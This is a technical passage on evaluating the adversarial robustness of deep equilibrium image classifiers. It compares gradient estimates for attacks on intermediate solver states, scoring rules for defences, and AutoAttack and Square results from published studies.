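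#### When the adjoint converges

Write K_n for (J − I)ᵀ at z_n, c_n for ∂L/∂z at z_n, and u* for the adjoint at the fixed point. With β = 1, the error after one step is

u_{n+1} − u* = (I − B_nᵀK_n)(u_n − u*) − B_nᵀ(K_n u* + c_n).

The last term goes to zero as z_n approaches the fixed point, provided that J and ∂L/∂z are continuous there and the matrices B_n stay bounded. The first term shrinks if the norm of I − B_nᵀK_n stays below some constant less than 1, so B_n has to be a reasonable estimate of the inverse. Classical theory for Broyden's method guarantees this when the solver starts near the fixed point with a good initial estimate. A DEQ starts from zero with B_0 = −I, but zero may be far from the fixed point and −I may be a poor estimate of the inverse.

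The forward solver also has to converge, and it may not. Ramzi and colleagues write that their solver never converged in practice. They also cite numerical studies of Broyden's method in which the search directions never met the spanning condition that would force B_n to approach the exact inverse. The simultaneous adjoint can tolerate moderate errors in B_n, but it has no guarantee on a typical trained DEQ.

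An attack does not need that guarantee, only a direction that raises the loss at the exit state. The attacker can check whether the attack worked by running the model on the resulting image. For an early exit, using a fully converged adjoint could even be a mistake, as in the example with a = 1.5.

#### Which adjoint to use against which state

Yang, Pang and Liu tried different pairings of adjoints and states and found that u_{n+1} gives the strongest attack on z_n. This makes sense because the solver computes u_{n+1} from the Jacobian and the loss gradient at z_n, while u_n depends only on earlier states and is out of date if the loss gradient changes much from one state to the next.

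This pairing does not always work, however. Consider the toy example with a = 1.5 and a loss that rises with the output. There, u_1 is 1, the correct derivative for z_1, but u_2 is −2, which has the wrong sign for z_1. The loss gradient is constant in this example, so a newer adjoint has no advantage. A tester can try both u_n and u_{n+1}, since the second pairing requires only one more PGD run.

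#### The adjoint Broyden method

Ramzi and colleagues used an older relative of this technique, the adjoint Broyden method of Schlenkrich, Griewank and Walther (2010), in the variant of SHINE that makes extra updates for the backward pass. It changes how the solver builds B_n. With v_n = B_nᵀ ∂L/∂z, which is SHINE's current estimate of u apart from its sign, the new matrix has to satisfy

v_nᵀ (J − I) B_{n+1} = v_nᵀ,

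where J is now the Jacobian at z_{n+1}. The new estimate must therefore act as an exact inverse along v_n, the direction that matters for the gradient.

The method's convergence theorem is stronger than the one for ordinary SHINE because it does not need the search directions to span the whole space. It assumes that z_n converges to a fixed point and that the inverse estimates stay bounded. Each update requires a product with Jᵀ and stored activations of the layer, so it uses about the same resources as an adjoint step. On DEQs, Ramzi and colleagues found that the method's gradients correlated well with the true ones, but a sharp initial drop in performance hurt their ImageNet training, and they left the method out of their main DEQ results.

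For an attacker, the main difference is that the adjoint Broyden method changes the solver's path. The forward update uses B_n, so different matrices lead to different intermediate states. If the adjoint Broyden solver and the deployed solver both converge, they may still reach the same final state, but an attacker who targets z_3 would compute the gradient of a z_3 that the deployed model never produces. The simultaneous adjoint uses B_n without changing it, so the path stays the same. This distinction did not matter for Ramzi and colleagues' goal of faster training.

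### Unrolled intermediates

The second method of Yang, Pang and Liu ignores B_n. It computes the unrolled phantom gradient, but starts the k damped steps from an intermediate state z_i instead of the final one:

w_0 = z_i, w_{j+1} = (1 − λ)w_j + λf(w_j; x).

The result is the gradient of the loss at w_k, with z_i held constant. The attacker can choose the starting state i, the number of steps k and the damping factor λ separately, and i does not have to equal the exit step m.

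The method makes two approximations. It ignores the image's effect on z_i, and it replaces the solver's next few steps with damped iteration, so w_k is usually not the state the model predicts from.

More steps do not necessarily help against an early exit. Take the earlier layer with two state components,

Jᵀ = [[0.5, −0.6], [0, 0.5]], ∂f/∂x = I, ∂L/∂z = (1, 1),

and suppose the model uses plain iteration and exits at z_3. The true gradient is then the sum of three terms of the Neumann series, (0.55, 1.75). Unrolling without damping gives these results:

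| Unrolled steps k | Gradient estimate | Gain from a sign step at z_3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 2.3ε |
| 3 | (0.55, 1.75) | 2.3ε |
| 5 | (−0.0125, 1.9375) | 1.2ε |
| Very many | (−0.4, 2) | 1.2ε |

Unrolling three solver steps gives the exact gradient of the intermediate state, and unrolling just one gives the correct signs. A long unroll approaches the gradient of the fixed point, whose first component has a different sign, and attacking with it loses almost half the gain. The truncated series is the correct gradient for an early exit, although it approximates the final state's gradient poorly.

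Yang, Pang and Liu saw the same tendency in a trained model. The strongest attack against z_3 unrolled z_1 for a single step, and long unrolls from early states weakened the attack. One step from z_1 probably lands closer to z_3 than a long unroll does. Their undamped steps may also have moved away from the states that Broyden's method passes through, particularly if the layer was not a contraction.

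For very early exits, the attacker may not need to estimate the gradient. With α = 1, the first Broyden step applies the layer once to zero, so ordinary backpropagation gives the exact derivative of z_1. An exit at z_3 adds two more steps, so differentiating through the solver's updates, as suggested earlier for eight steps, takes little memory. If this is too slow for the full test set, a tester can still use it on a few dozen images to check the signs of the other two gradients.

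### Averaged gradients for the ensemble defence

Against the ensemble defence, the attacker can estimate a gradient G_n for the loss at each state, by either method, and follow the average:

G = (G_1 + G_2 + … + G_N) / N.

This raises the average of the separate losses, which is not quite the loss of the averaged state. If the classifier head is linear and the loss is cross-entropy, the loss is a convex function of the state, so

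L(z̄) ≤ (L(z_1) + … + L(z_N)) / N.

The attacker is then increasing an upper bound on L(z̄), the loss that matters, and the bound can rise while L(z̄) does not. For example, the attack may keep raising the loss at one state that the classifier already gets badly wrong.

By the chain rule, the derivative of L(z̄) is the average of (dz_n/dx)ᵀ ∂L/∂z, with ∂L/∂z taken at z̄ in every term. The attacker can match this more closely by averaging the unrolled states first, passing that average to the classifier head and backpropagating once. The derivatives of the individual states are still approximate, but the attack now targets the correct loss. Running both versions is safer, since neither is certain to be stronger in practice.

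### Both attacks inside PGD

In the pseudocode below, m is the exit step, η is the PGD step size, and Π clips the image back into the allowed ball. The simultaneous adjoint pairs u_{m+1} with z_m.

```
Simultaneous adjoint

for each PGD step:
    z = 0,  u = 0,  B = -I
    for n = 0 to m:
        g = f(z; x) - z
        h = J^T u + dL/dz - u        (J and dL/dz at z)
        u = u - beta * B^T h
        if n < m:
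            z_new = z - alpha * B g
            update B from the changes in z and g
            z = z_new
    G = (df/dx at z)^T u
    x = Pi(x + eta * sign(G))
```

```
Unrolled intermediates

for each PGD step:
    run the forward solver to z_i, without gradient tracking
    w = z_i
    repeat k times, with gradient tracking:
        w = (1 - lambda) * w + lambda * f(w; x)
    G = gradient of L(w, y) with respect to x
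    x = Pi(x + eta * sign(G))
```

As with any unrolled attack, the tester then classifies the finished image again with the deployed solver, reading the prediction at the deployed exit.

Yang, Pang and Liu measured 6,479 milliseconds per batch for the simultaneous adjoint and 5,369 for unrolled intermediates, a difference of about a fifth. The simultaneous adjoint also tends to be the weaker attack. Yang, Li and colleagues dropped it because unrolled intermediates were consistently stronger in their tests, and it failed the earlier sanity test on an undefended model.

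It may still be worth running occasionally. Its errors have a different source from those of unrolling, so it may succeed on images that unrolling misses.

### A grid of 144 attacks

An attacker has three settings to choose and can easily pick a weak combination. Yang, Li and colleagues therefore ran the 144 attacks mentioned earlier, which cover every combination of eight starting states, one to nine unrolled steps, and damping factors of 0.5 and 1.

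They give the most detail for their most heavily defended model. They trained it with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between predictions on clean and attacked images, and took the loss at random states. At test time this model also adjusts its own input as the solver runs. After every second iteration, it takes ten small gradient steps on the image to make its prediction more confident. These are the strongest attacks from each starting state with λ = 0.5:

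| Starting state | Best number of steps k | Accuracy under PGD-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| z_1 | 8 | 55.65 |
| z_2 | 7 | 55.54 |
| z_3 | 5 | 55.18 |
| z_4 | 5 | 55.24 |
| z_5 | 5 | 55.53 |
| z_6 | 5 | 55.59 |
| z_7 | 4 | 55.54 |
| z_8 | 5 | 55.68 |

The strongest attacks start from the middle states, z_3 to z_5, and Yang, Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in their other TRADES-trained models. But the results in the column differ by at most half a percentage point, about 50 of the 10,000 test images. The choice of starting state therefore hardly matters for this model, as long as k suits that state.

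Damping matters much more. Without damping (λ = 1), the best attack started at z_7 and left the model with 59.14% accuracy, four points higher than the best attack with λ = 0.5 did. A tester who copied the undamped setting of Yang, Pang and Liu would have overestimated this model's robustness by at least four points.

Without damping, one step gave the strongest attack from every starting state. Yang, Li and colleagues infer that with λ = 0.5 the gradient becomes more accurate as k grows. That fits the toy layer with a = −1.1, where the undamped series diverges and the damped one quickly converges. The earlier study may have preferred λ = 1 because Yang, Pang and Liu found a single step best against an exit at z_3, and damping has little to stabilise after one step. The later study used a later exit, z_7. The two studies also trained their models differently, and the detailed comparison of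 damping factors covers only one model, so a tester should try both values of λ.

The number of steps can matter more when the attack changes its own step size. Yang, Li and colleagues gave seven of the strongest settings, all with λ = 0.5, to APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack that keeps the cross-entropy loss:

| Starting state and steps | PGD-10 accuracy (%) | APGD accuracy (%) |
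|---|---|---|
| z_3, k = 4 | 55.36 | 56.75 |
| z_3, k = 5 | 55.18 | 53.29 |
| z_3, k = 6 | 55.24 | 56.95 |
| z_3, k = 7 | 55.35 | 57.07 |
| z_4, k = 5 | 55.24 | 53.38 |
| z_5, k = 5 | 55.53 | 53.92 |
| z_6, k = 5 | 55.59 | 53.91 |

They describe APGD as the stronger attack, but it is stronger only in the four settings with k = 5. From z_3, using four or six steps instead of five weakens APGD by about 3.5 points and changes PGD by less than 0.2. The model was also trained with five unrolled steps, so its gradient may be unusually accurate at k = 5. Yang, Pang and Liu had argued that AutoAttack overfits to errors in unrolled gradients, which would explain why APGD weakens more at other values of k. Still, such a sharp change between neighbouring settings is odd, and a difference in how the attacks were run could also produce it.

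None of the gradients in the grid pass through the model's adjustments to its own input, so they all miss part of what the model computes. The figure that Yang, Li and colleagues report is the lowest accuracy under any single attack over the whole test set. A stricter measure would count an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.

A full grid is slow but feasible. At 5,369 milliseconds per batch, 144 attacks take about 13 minutes per batch, or a little under a day for the CIFAR-10 test set in batches of 96. It is faster to search the grid on a few hundred images and run only the few best settings on the rest. The search should cover k and λ thoroughly, even if it tries only two or three starting states.

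### Consistency DEQs and the choice of output

For an ordinary DEQ, a very early exit can ruin clean accuracy, which limits the appeal of the defence. Lin, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Deep Equilibrium Models*, trained models for which early exits are practical. A consistency DEQ learns from a finished DEQ, its teacher, to map any state on the solver's path directly to the end of that path. The user then decides how many times to run the network. On ImageNet, they measured the following:

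| Network evaluations | Ordinary multiscale DEQ, accuracy (%) | Consistency DEQ, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 47.12 |
| 2 | 9.70 | 58.28 |
| 8 | 71.29 | 74.04 |

Converting a trained model is also cheap. On ImageNet it took 4.5 hours, compared with 57.4 hours to train the teacher.

Changing the number of evaluations produces a different classifier, even though the weights are the same. An image that fools the model at eight evaluations may not fool it at two, and vice versa. Someone who runs the model with two evaluations on a slow device and eight on a server therefore has to measure robustness at both settings.

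The right gradient is easier to identify than for an ordinary DEQ, because the output comes from a short, fixed sequence of steps. At time t, the model returns

c(t) z_t + (1 − c(t)) P(z_t, t, x),

where c(t) rises from 0 towards 1 along the path. For the first step, P is simply the trained network. For later steps, it is an Anderson acceleration update, which combines the last two states and the network's outputs for them. An attacker can backpropagate through all the steps and needs no approximate inverse. The weights in the Anderson update depend on the image as well, so code that treats them as constants would drop part of the gradient.

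The teacher's implicit gradient would be a poor substitute because it is computed with different weights, at an equilibrium that a one-step model only approximates. The approximation is still rough after one evaluation, when accuracy is 27 points lower than after eight.

Lin and colleagues report no adversarial tests of these models, and there appears to be no published attack on them. The models are trained only on clean solver paths, so even an adversarially trained teacher might not pass on its robustness. Changing the step count for speed could therefore also change the model's robustness, and nobody has measured by how much.

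## How far reported robustness falls under intermediate-state attacks

When Yang, Pang and Liu attacked their adversarially trained DEQs at the final state with PGD-10, an earlier state kept much more accuracy than the final one:

| DEQ-Large model | Accuracy at the final state (%) | Accuracy at the early exit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8/7 unrolling-trained | 42.67 | 51.90 |
| 50/50 implicit-trained | 36.70 | 73.93 |

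They call this the robustness accumulation effect. It appeared in both the implicit-trained and the unrolling-trained models. In the implicit-trained models, the early states looked more robust as the solver budget grew.

The 73.93% accuracy under attack is slightly higher than the 50/50 model's accuracy on clean images at its final state (73.51%). An attack that does so little damage was probably not aimed at the state being scored, so the result is weak evidence that an early exit improves robustness, although it does save computation.

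Yang, Pang and Liu attribute the apparent gain in robustness to gradient obfuscation, since the ready-made attack targets only the final state. They compare this to what happens in neural ordinary differential equations, where a solver with a loose error tolerance can hide the useful gradient after adversarial training.

In the DEQ without adversarial training, the states from z_2 to z_8 classify between 82.62% and 92.53% of clean images correctly, but ready-made PGD-10 reduced the accuracy of all seven to 0.00%. A badly aimed attack therefore spared the other states only after adversarial training. One possible reason is that a perturbation of 8/255 is far more than an undefended model can withstand, so an attack can succeed even when much of the perturbation is wasted, while an adversarially trained model leaves less room for waste.

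Ordinary networks show a similar effect between layers. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) attached linear classifiers to many layers of a ResNet152 and attacked one layer at a time on CIFAR-10, also at 8/255. Attacks on early layers did not fool the classifiers on middle or late layers, and attacks on late layers likewise failed on early and middle ones. So even in a network with no solver, high accuracy at one layer under an attack on another is weak evidence of robustness.

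### Accuracy when the attack targets the right state

Yang, Pang and Liu next attacked three versions of each model, which predicted from the final state, from the early exit or from the average of all states. The attacks took their gradient at the final state, at an intermediate state or as an average over the states. These are the results for the 8/7 unrolling-trained DEQ-Large with unrolled gradients, where the early exit is z_3. Each cell gives accuracy under PGD-10 and then under AutoAttack:

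| Model predicts from | Clean (%) | Gradient at final state (%) | Gradient at intermediate state (%) | Averaged gradient (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 78.03 | 42.67 / 37.27 | 62.24 / 65.53 | 51.52 / 49.66 |
| Early state | 79.57 | 51.90 / 56.86 | 29.38 / 25.41 | 34.20 / 49.74 |
| Average of states | 79.67 | 49.02 / 50.45 | 55.10 / 58.63 | 47.12 / 48.37 |

The early exit's accuracy under PGD-10 drops from 51.90% to 29.38% when the attack targets an intermediate state. At least 2,252 of the 10,000 test images therefore had an adversarial example that the ready-made attack missed. AutoAttack with the same gradient lowers the early exit's accuracy to 25.41%. The early exit looked nine points more robust than the final state, but its robust accuracy is at least 12 points below the lowest figure reported for the final state.

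Early-exit accuracy falls much further in the 50/50 implicit-trained model, from roughly 75% to 12.44%, which is a third of its final-state accuracy under PGD-10. This model had the larger apparent gain of the two, but its early exit was less robust.

The intermediate-state attack is weaker against the final state, where it leaves 62.24% accuracy, nearly 20 points more than the ready-made attack does. In every row of the table, the lowest accuracy under either algorithm comes from the gradient that matches the state used for prediction. Replacing the ready-made attack with an intermediate-state one, instead of using both, would therefore make an ordinary DEQ look much more robust.

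The ensemble defence loses only 1.9 points, from 49.02% to 47.12%. The final state is part of the average, so the ready-made attack already targets part of the defence. An attack must also work on several states at once, and a perturbation that works on one may fail on the others. The attack on the average may also still be weak, as the AutoAttack results below suggest.

The simultaneous adjoint, which estimates the gradient in a different way, gives the same pattern on this model:

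| Model predicts from | Gradient at final state (%) | Gradient at intermediate state (%) | Averaged gradient (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 49.81 / 51.48 | 59.49 / 61.95 | 54.91 / 52.95 |
| Early state | 54.90 / 61.12 | 39.19 / 55.47 | 42.76 / 56.84 |
| Average of states | 51.52 / 56.06 | 52.43 / 58.69 | 49.47 / 55.02 |

The matching gradient again gives the lowest accuracy in each row. Yang, Pang and Liu also attacked the final state using the adjoint from each solver step separately, and later adjoints produced steadily stronger attacks.

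For the intermediate column of these tables, however, Yang, Pang and Liu chose the gradient that did the most damage to the early exit, then used the same gradient against the final state and the average. They did not search for the intermediate gradient that would do the most damage to each of these two versions of the model, so the lowest figures for both come from a narrower search than the early exit's.

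### The larger model

The pattern is much less tidy for DEQ-XL, the unrolling-trained model with 48 million parameters:

| Gradient method | Model predicts from | Gradient at final state (%) | Gradient at intermediate state (%) | Averaged gradient (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolled | Final state | 48.58 / 43.97 | 65.94 / 72.76 | 58.23 / 69.83 |
| Unrolled | Early state | 52.08 / 56.58 | 55.70 / 62.67 | 48.88 / 62.87 |
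| Unrolled | Average of states | 51.70 / 54.09 | 59.71 / 66.90 | 53.23 / 56.45 |
| Simultaneous adjoint | Final state | 55.80 / 58.21 | 55.80 / 58.21 | 67.30 / 64.24 |
| Simultaneous adjoint | Early state | 51.40 / 58.92 | 51.40 / 58.92 | 60.78 / 62.98 |
| Simultaneous adjoint | Average of states | 52.87 / 58.08 | 52.87 / 58.08 | 61.40 / 62.23 |

Here the unrolled intermediate gradient is weaker against the early exit than the ready-made attack. The strongest attack on the early exit uses the averaged gradient and lowers accuracy by only 3.2 points, from 52.08% to 48.88%. For the simultaneous adjoint, the final and intermediate columns are identical, probably because the final adjoint was the best candidate.

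Perhaps the states of the larger model lie closer together, so that an attack on one works on all of them. But the attacks may also have failed. Averaging the unrolled gradients is the natural way to attack the average of the states, yet on DEQ-XL it does worse than using only the last state, which is hard to explain if the individual gradients are accurate.

### Scoring a model with several defences

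Yang, Pang and Liu reduce each set of results to one number. For each defence they take the lowest accuracy under any attack, and then they report the highest of those minima. On DEQ-Large this gives:

| Defence | Strongest attack | Lowest accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | AutoAttack, gradient at the final state | 37.27 |
| Early exit | AutoAttack, gradient at an intermediate state | 25.41 |
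| Average of states | PGD-10, averaged gradient | 47.12 |

The score is 47.12%. For DEQ-XL the three minima are 43.97%, 48.88% and 51.70%, so its score is 51.70%.

The defender must choose and deploy a way of predicting before the attacker chooses any attack. Reversing this order would let the defender pick the best exit after seeing the attack. For the PGD-10 results on DEQ-Large, that would raise the score to 51.52%, an accuracy that no deployed version of the model has.

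The 47.12% score is for the best defence and applies only when the model is deployed with averaging. A standard DEQ predicts from its final state, and DEQ-Large scores at most 37.27% when run that way.

The rule also does not account for clean accuracy. For the DEQ without adversarial training, robust accuracy is 0% when predicting from the final state or from the average, and 1.31% when exiting at z_1. The rule therefore selects the exit at z_1, which classifies only 38.81% of clean images correctly. This hardly matters for DEQ-Large, where the clean accuracies of the three defences are within two points of each other. But a tester who compares many exits should set a minimum clean accuracy first.

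### One attack for the whole test set, or the worst attack for each image

The 47.12% figure is the accuracy under one attack, not the share of images the model classifies correctly under every attack. Suppose attack A makes the model misclassify images 1 to 5 out of ten, and attack B makes it misclassify images 4 to 8. Accuracy is 50% under each attack, but the model classifies only images 9 and 10 correctly under both, which is 20%.

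The per-image figure counts an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. It cannot exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack, and it equals that accuracy only if the strongest attack succeeds on every image where any other attack succeeds. In practice, some attacks nearly always fail on images where others succeed. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports both figures for ordinary networks. One WideResNet-34-10 had 49.73% accuracy under AutoAttack, the strongest single attack in the comparison, and a per-image figure of 48.10% across all the attacks.

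A drop of that size would put DEQ-Large below 46%. The actual drop could be larger, because attacks on different solver states probably succeed on the same images less often than the usual attacks on an ordinary network, which all target the same output. Yang, Pang and Liu could have measured the drop without running new attacks by recording which images survived each attack.

### Comparison with ordinary networks

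Yang, Pang and Liu compared the two DEQs with published results for adversarially trained networks of about the same size. The rows for the final state come from the tables above:

| Model | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Lower of the two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 | 48.51 |
| DEQ-Large, average of states | 79.67 | 47.12 | 48.37 | 47.12 |
| DEQ-Large, final state | 78.03 | 42.67 | 37.27 | 37.27 |
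| WideResNet-34-10 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 | 52.19 |
| DEQ-XL, average of states | 81.17 | 51.70 | 54.09 | 51.70 |
| DEQ-XL, final state | 82.92 | 48.58 | 43.97 | 43.97 |

They describe the DEQs as competitive with the ordinary networks or even slightly more robust. The claim of greater robustness is based on the AutoAttack results, where DEQ-XL leads by 1.9 points with 54.09% accuracy. But PGD-10 lowers DEQ-XL's accuracy to 51.70%, so the AutoAttack figure overstates its robustness. When each model is judged by its lower accuracy under the two attacks, both DEQs trail the ordinary networks, by 1.4 and 0.5 points. With ordinary final-state prediction, they trail by 11 and 8 points.

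The comparison also favored the DEQs, because each was scored on the best of three prediction methods, while each ordinary network had only one. A year later, Yang, Li and colleagues wrote that the general DEQs in the earlier study were still less robust to white-box attacks than ordinary networks, which fits the figures better.

Part of the remaining gap may come from training rather than the architecture. Weight decay, which keeps weights small, is important for training robust ordinary networks. When Yang, Li and colleagues tried it on a DEQ at a standard strength, the loss became undefined after about 20 epochs, so they trained without it. DEQs might do better with a training recipe designed for them, but nobody has shown that yet.

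### When AutoAttack does worse than PGD

In 30 of the 36 comparisons in the tables above, DEQs were more accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD-10. AutoAttack should nearly always lower accuracy more than PGD-10, because it includes two improved versions of PGD. On the two ordinary networks, it lowered accuracy by 5.1 and 4.4 points more.

Yang, Pang and Liu suggest two causes. AutoAttack may overfit to the state that supplies the gradient and produce images that do not fool the state used for prediction. The intermediate gradients are also only estimates, and their errors can take a more thorough search further in the wrong direction.

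The first explanation fits cases where the attack and the defence use different states. With averaged unrolled gradients, for instance, the early exit of DEQ-Large has 49.74% accuracy under AutoAttack but 34.20% under PGD-10. This could happen if AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it has fooled the averaged prediction. A tester can avoid the problem by having AutoAttack check success against the prediction the model will use.

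That explanation works less well for the simultaneous adjoint's intermediate gradient, which Yang, Pang and Liu chose for its effect on the early exit. In that case, accuracy is 55.47% under AutoAttack but 39.19% under PGD-10, so the model misclassified at least 1,628 images under PGD-10 that it classified correctly under AutoAttack, supposedly the stronger attack. An inaccurate gradient seems the likelier cause.

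AutoAttack worked normally where the gradient was good. Against final-state prediction, with the unrolled gradient that suits these models, it beat PGD-10 by 5.4 points on DEQ-Large and 4.6 on DEQ-XL, almost the same gains as on the ordinary networks. It also beat PGD-10 by 4.0 points against the early exit of DEQ-Large when the unrolled gradient came from an intermediate state.

By contrast, AutoAttack did not beat PGD-10 against the average of states in any of the 12 comparisons across both models. Averaging the states won under the scoring rule, so both headline figures come from the defence with the weakest evidence that the attack was working. Choosing the highest minimum makes such a result more likely, because a defence can have a high minimum either by being robust or by being hard to attack properly.

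If a better gradient gave AutoAttack its usual advantage of about five points over PGD-10, then with averaging, DEQ-Large would keep about 42% and DEQ-XL about 47%. These figures are rough guesses. Averaging would still be ahead of final-state prediction, but well behind the ordinary networks.

### The 2023 re-evaluation

Yang, Li and colleagues addressed several of these problems. They ran their grid of 144 attacks on a baseline DEQ-Large and on versions that adjust the input at test time, compute the training loss at random solver states, or do both. For models trained with PGD, the results were:

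| Model | Ready-made PGD-10 (%) | Strongest intermediate-state PGD-10 (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50.55 | 49.45 | 1.10 |
| Adjusted input | 53.01 | 51.62 | 1.39 |
| Loss at random states | 51.05 | 48.18 | 2.87 |
| Both | 54.91 | 49.22 | 5.69 |

The falls are far smaller than the 22.5-point fall at the early exit of the 2022 model, probably mainly because of the choice of exit. These models predict from z_7, one iteration before the end, while the 2022 model used z_3. An attack on the final state should transfer much better to z_7 than to z_3.

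Even small falls in measured robustness can change which model looks best. Under ready-made PGD-10, the model with both changes beats the baseline by 4.4 points and ranks first of the four. Under the intermediate-state attacks, it ranks third, 0.2 points below the baseline. The model trained with the loss at random states also drops below the baseline.

For the models trained with TRADES, the order stays the same under PGD-10:

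| Model | Ready-made PGD-10 (%) | Strongest intermediate-state PGD-10 (%) | Fall (points) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 51.92 | 50.46 | 1.46 | 50.33 |
| Adjusted input | 53.74 | 51.41 | 2.33 | 50.52 |
| Loss at random states | 52.67 | 51.10 | 1.57 | 49.64 |
| Both | 56.09 | 55.18 | 0.91 | 51.50 |

AutoAttack now gives the lowest robustness figure for every model, as it normally does on ordinary networks. Yang, Li and colleagues attribute this to their search over starting states and step counts, which let them avoid the least accurate gradients. The result is some evidence that the attack works properly, but a better gradient could still exist.

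For the model in the last row, changing the attack algorithm mattered more than changing the state the attack started from. This model lost the least under intermediate-state PGD-10, only 0.91 points, but lost another 3.7 under AutoAttack. Its lead over the baseline shrank from 4.7 points to 1.2. The 144 versions of PGD-10 covered the choice of gradient thoroughly, but they all used ten steps and the same loss.

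AutoAttack used only one setting from the grid on that model, five unrolled steps from z_3. Other settings could have fooled other images, so 51.50% is probably too high. It is still 2.4 points above a TRADES-trained ResNet-18's 49.14% under AutoAttack, and the baseline DEQ is 1.2 points above the ResNet-18. Yang, Li and colleagues give no error bars, and margins this small could easily disappear with a different training run or a slightly better attack.

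They also retrained the 2022 method with PGD and measured 47.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the original 47.12%. The two results do not confirm each other, because the new model predicts from z_7 while the original figure comes from averaging all the states.

### Robustness results since 2023

Ordinary networks have reached much higher robust accuracy, mostly through larger models and more training data. In April 2026 the highest-ranked CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard at 8/255, a WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million extra synthetic images, had 73.71% robust accuracy. The second-ranked model scored higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but an attack adapted to its unusual activation step cut that to 73.10%. Ordinary networks with a nonstandard component therefore also need to be tested with adaptive attacks.

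A fairer comparison for DEQ-Large is a network of similar size. RobustBench lists a ResNet-18 trained without extra data at 52.48%, and a close variant trained with 100 million synthetic images at 58.50%. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained with a fast, low-compute method, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points over four runs. Yang, Li and colleagues' best DEQ is within about a point of the two results without extra data. Nobody appears to have trained a DEQ with synthetic images on that scale, so the gap to 73.71% is weak evidence about the architecture.

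No broader re-evaluation of DEQs seems to have followed the 2023 study. In their 2026 review of work on DEQ robustness, Sato and Iiduka list the 2022 study as the one on attacking these models correctly and the 2023 study as its follow-up on training. Most of the other work they list concerns mathematical guarantees, as does *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (2024).

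New defences have appeared, however, with less demanding tests. Chu, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-Stable Deep Equilibrium Models*, added a module that is meant to keep the fixed point of an attacked image in the same stable neighbourhood as that of the clean one. They evaluated it with two gradient attacks, PGD and an iterative version of FGSM. These are their PGD results on CIFAR-10, without adversarial training:

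| Model | Clean (%) | 2/255 (%) | 4/255 (%) | 6/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DEQ | 87.71 | 33.37 | 22.87 | 16.81 | 11.12 |
| With the stability module | 87.80 | 47.09 | 46.94 | 46.70 | 46.12 |

At 8/255, the module appears to make an ordinarily trained DEQ about as robust as Yang, Pang and Liu's adversarially trained one, with eight points more clean accuracy. But a perturbation of 2/255 lowers the model's accuracy by 41 points, while one four times as large lowers it by less than one point more. This plateau is one of the warning signs of a failing attack, and the ordinary DEQ does not show it. PGD seems to fool the model almost at once on some images and make no progress on the rest, which is what a vanishing gradient would produce.

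The iterative FGSM attack also reduced accuracy to 43.45% at 8/255, nearly three points below the 46.12% under PGD, so the PGD figure was already too high by Chu and colleagues' own results. There appears to be no published intermediate-state attack on this model. A quicker check would be to run the same PGD attack at 32/255 or 64/255, with enough steps to reach the edge of the perturbation ball. If accuracy stays near 46% at those sizes, the attack has stalled.

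## Independent checks: gradient-free attacks, transferred attacks and certificates

If every available gradient is approximate, trying more of them may not reveal an error they share. A tester therefore also needs evidence that does not depend on the model's own gradient. This evidence can come from attacks that use no gradient, attacks built on another model, or proofs that no attack of a given size can succeed.

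### Gradient-free attacks

The Square attack, which uses no gradient, exposed the unconverged 8/7 implicit-trained model that had looked 80% robust. On models whose solvers converge, Square is weaker than PGD, as it usually is on ordinary networks:

| Model | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | Square (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/7 unrolling-trained DEQ-Large | 78.03 | 42.67 | 45.34 |
| 18/20 implicit-trained DEQ-Large | 73.16 | 39.92 | 47.20 |
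| 2023 DEQ-Large, TRADES with both changes | 78.89 | 55.18 | 67.00 |

The results in the top two rows come from Yang, Pang and Liu, and those in the bottom row come from Yang, Li and colleagues. The 67% figure is based on only 1,000 test images, so its sampling error is about three points either way, much less than the 12-point gap.

PGD-10 lowered the unrolling-trained model's accuracy by only 2.7 points more than Square did. AutoAttack later reduced that accuracy to 37.27%, eight points lower than under Square, so the small gap was also a hint that PGD-10 had not reached full strength.

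Comparing average accuracy can also hide a group of images on which the gradient fails. Suppose PGD leaves 40% accuracy on nine tenths of the images and 80% on the rest, where the solver does not converge, while Square leaves 50% on both groups. PGD looks stronger overall because it leaves 44% accuracy, but at least 3% of all images survive PGD and are misclassified under Square. A tester should therefore count these images.

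Square is slow on a DEQ because every query runs the forward solver. Ramzi and colleagues measured 250 milliseconds for a batch of 32. At that speed, the full 5,000 queries on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about four and a half days. The real time is shorter because the search stops on an image once it succeeds, but a subset of 1,000 images is often a sensible compromise.

#### Why Square says little about intermediate states

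The Square attack lowers the margin of whichever output it queries. If it queries the final state, a good result suggests that the gradient at that state is reliable, but it does not test a model that predicts from z_3. Yang, Pang and Liu stress that both of their converged models still have gradient obfuscation at intermediate states. The model trained with unrolling passed the Square check, but its early-exit accuracy fell to 29.38% under an intermediate-state attack.

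The remedy, which needs no new gradient method, is to run Square on the scores the deployed model returns, whether they come from an early exit or an average of states.

Running AutoAttack, which includes Square, does not guarantee this, so it is safer to run Square separately. Square alone left the unrolling-trained model with 45.34% accuracy at its final state, so an AutoAttack run with a working Square component should leave about that much or less. But five of the six AutoAttack results for that state are higher, up to 65.53%. Those runs may have left Square out or, as suggested earlier, AutoAttack may have checked for success at a different state from the one used for prediction. AutoAttack runs Square only on images that survive its other attacks, so any image it wrongly counted as broken would never have reached Square.

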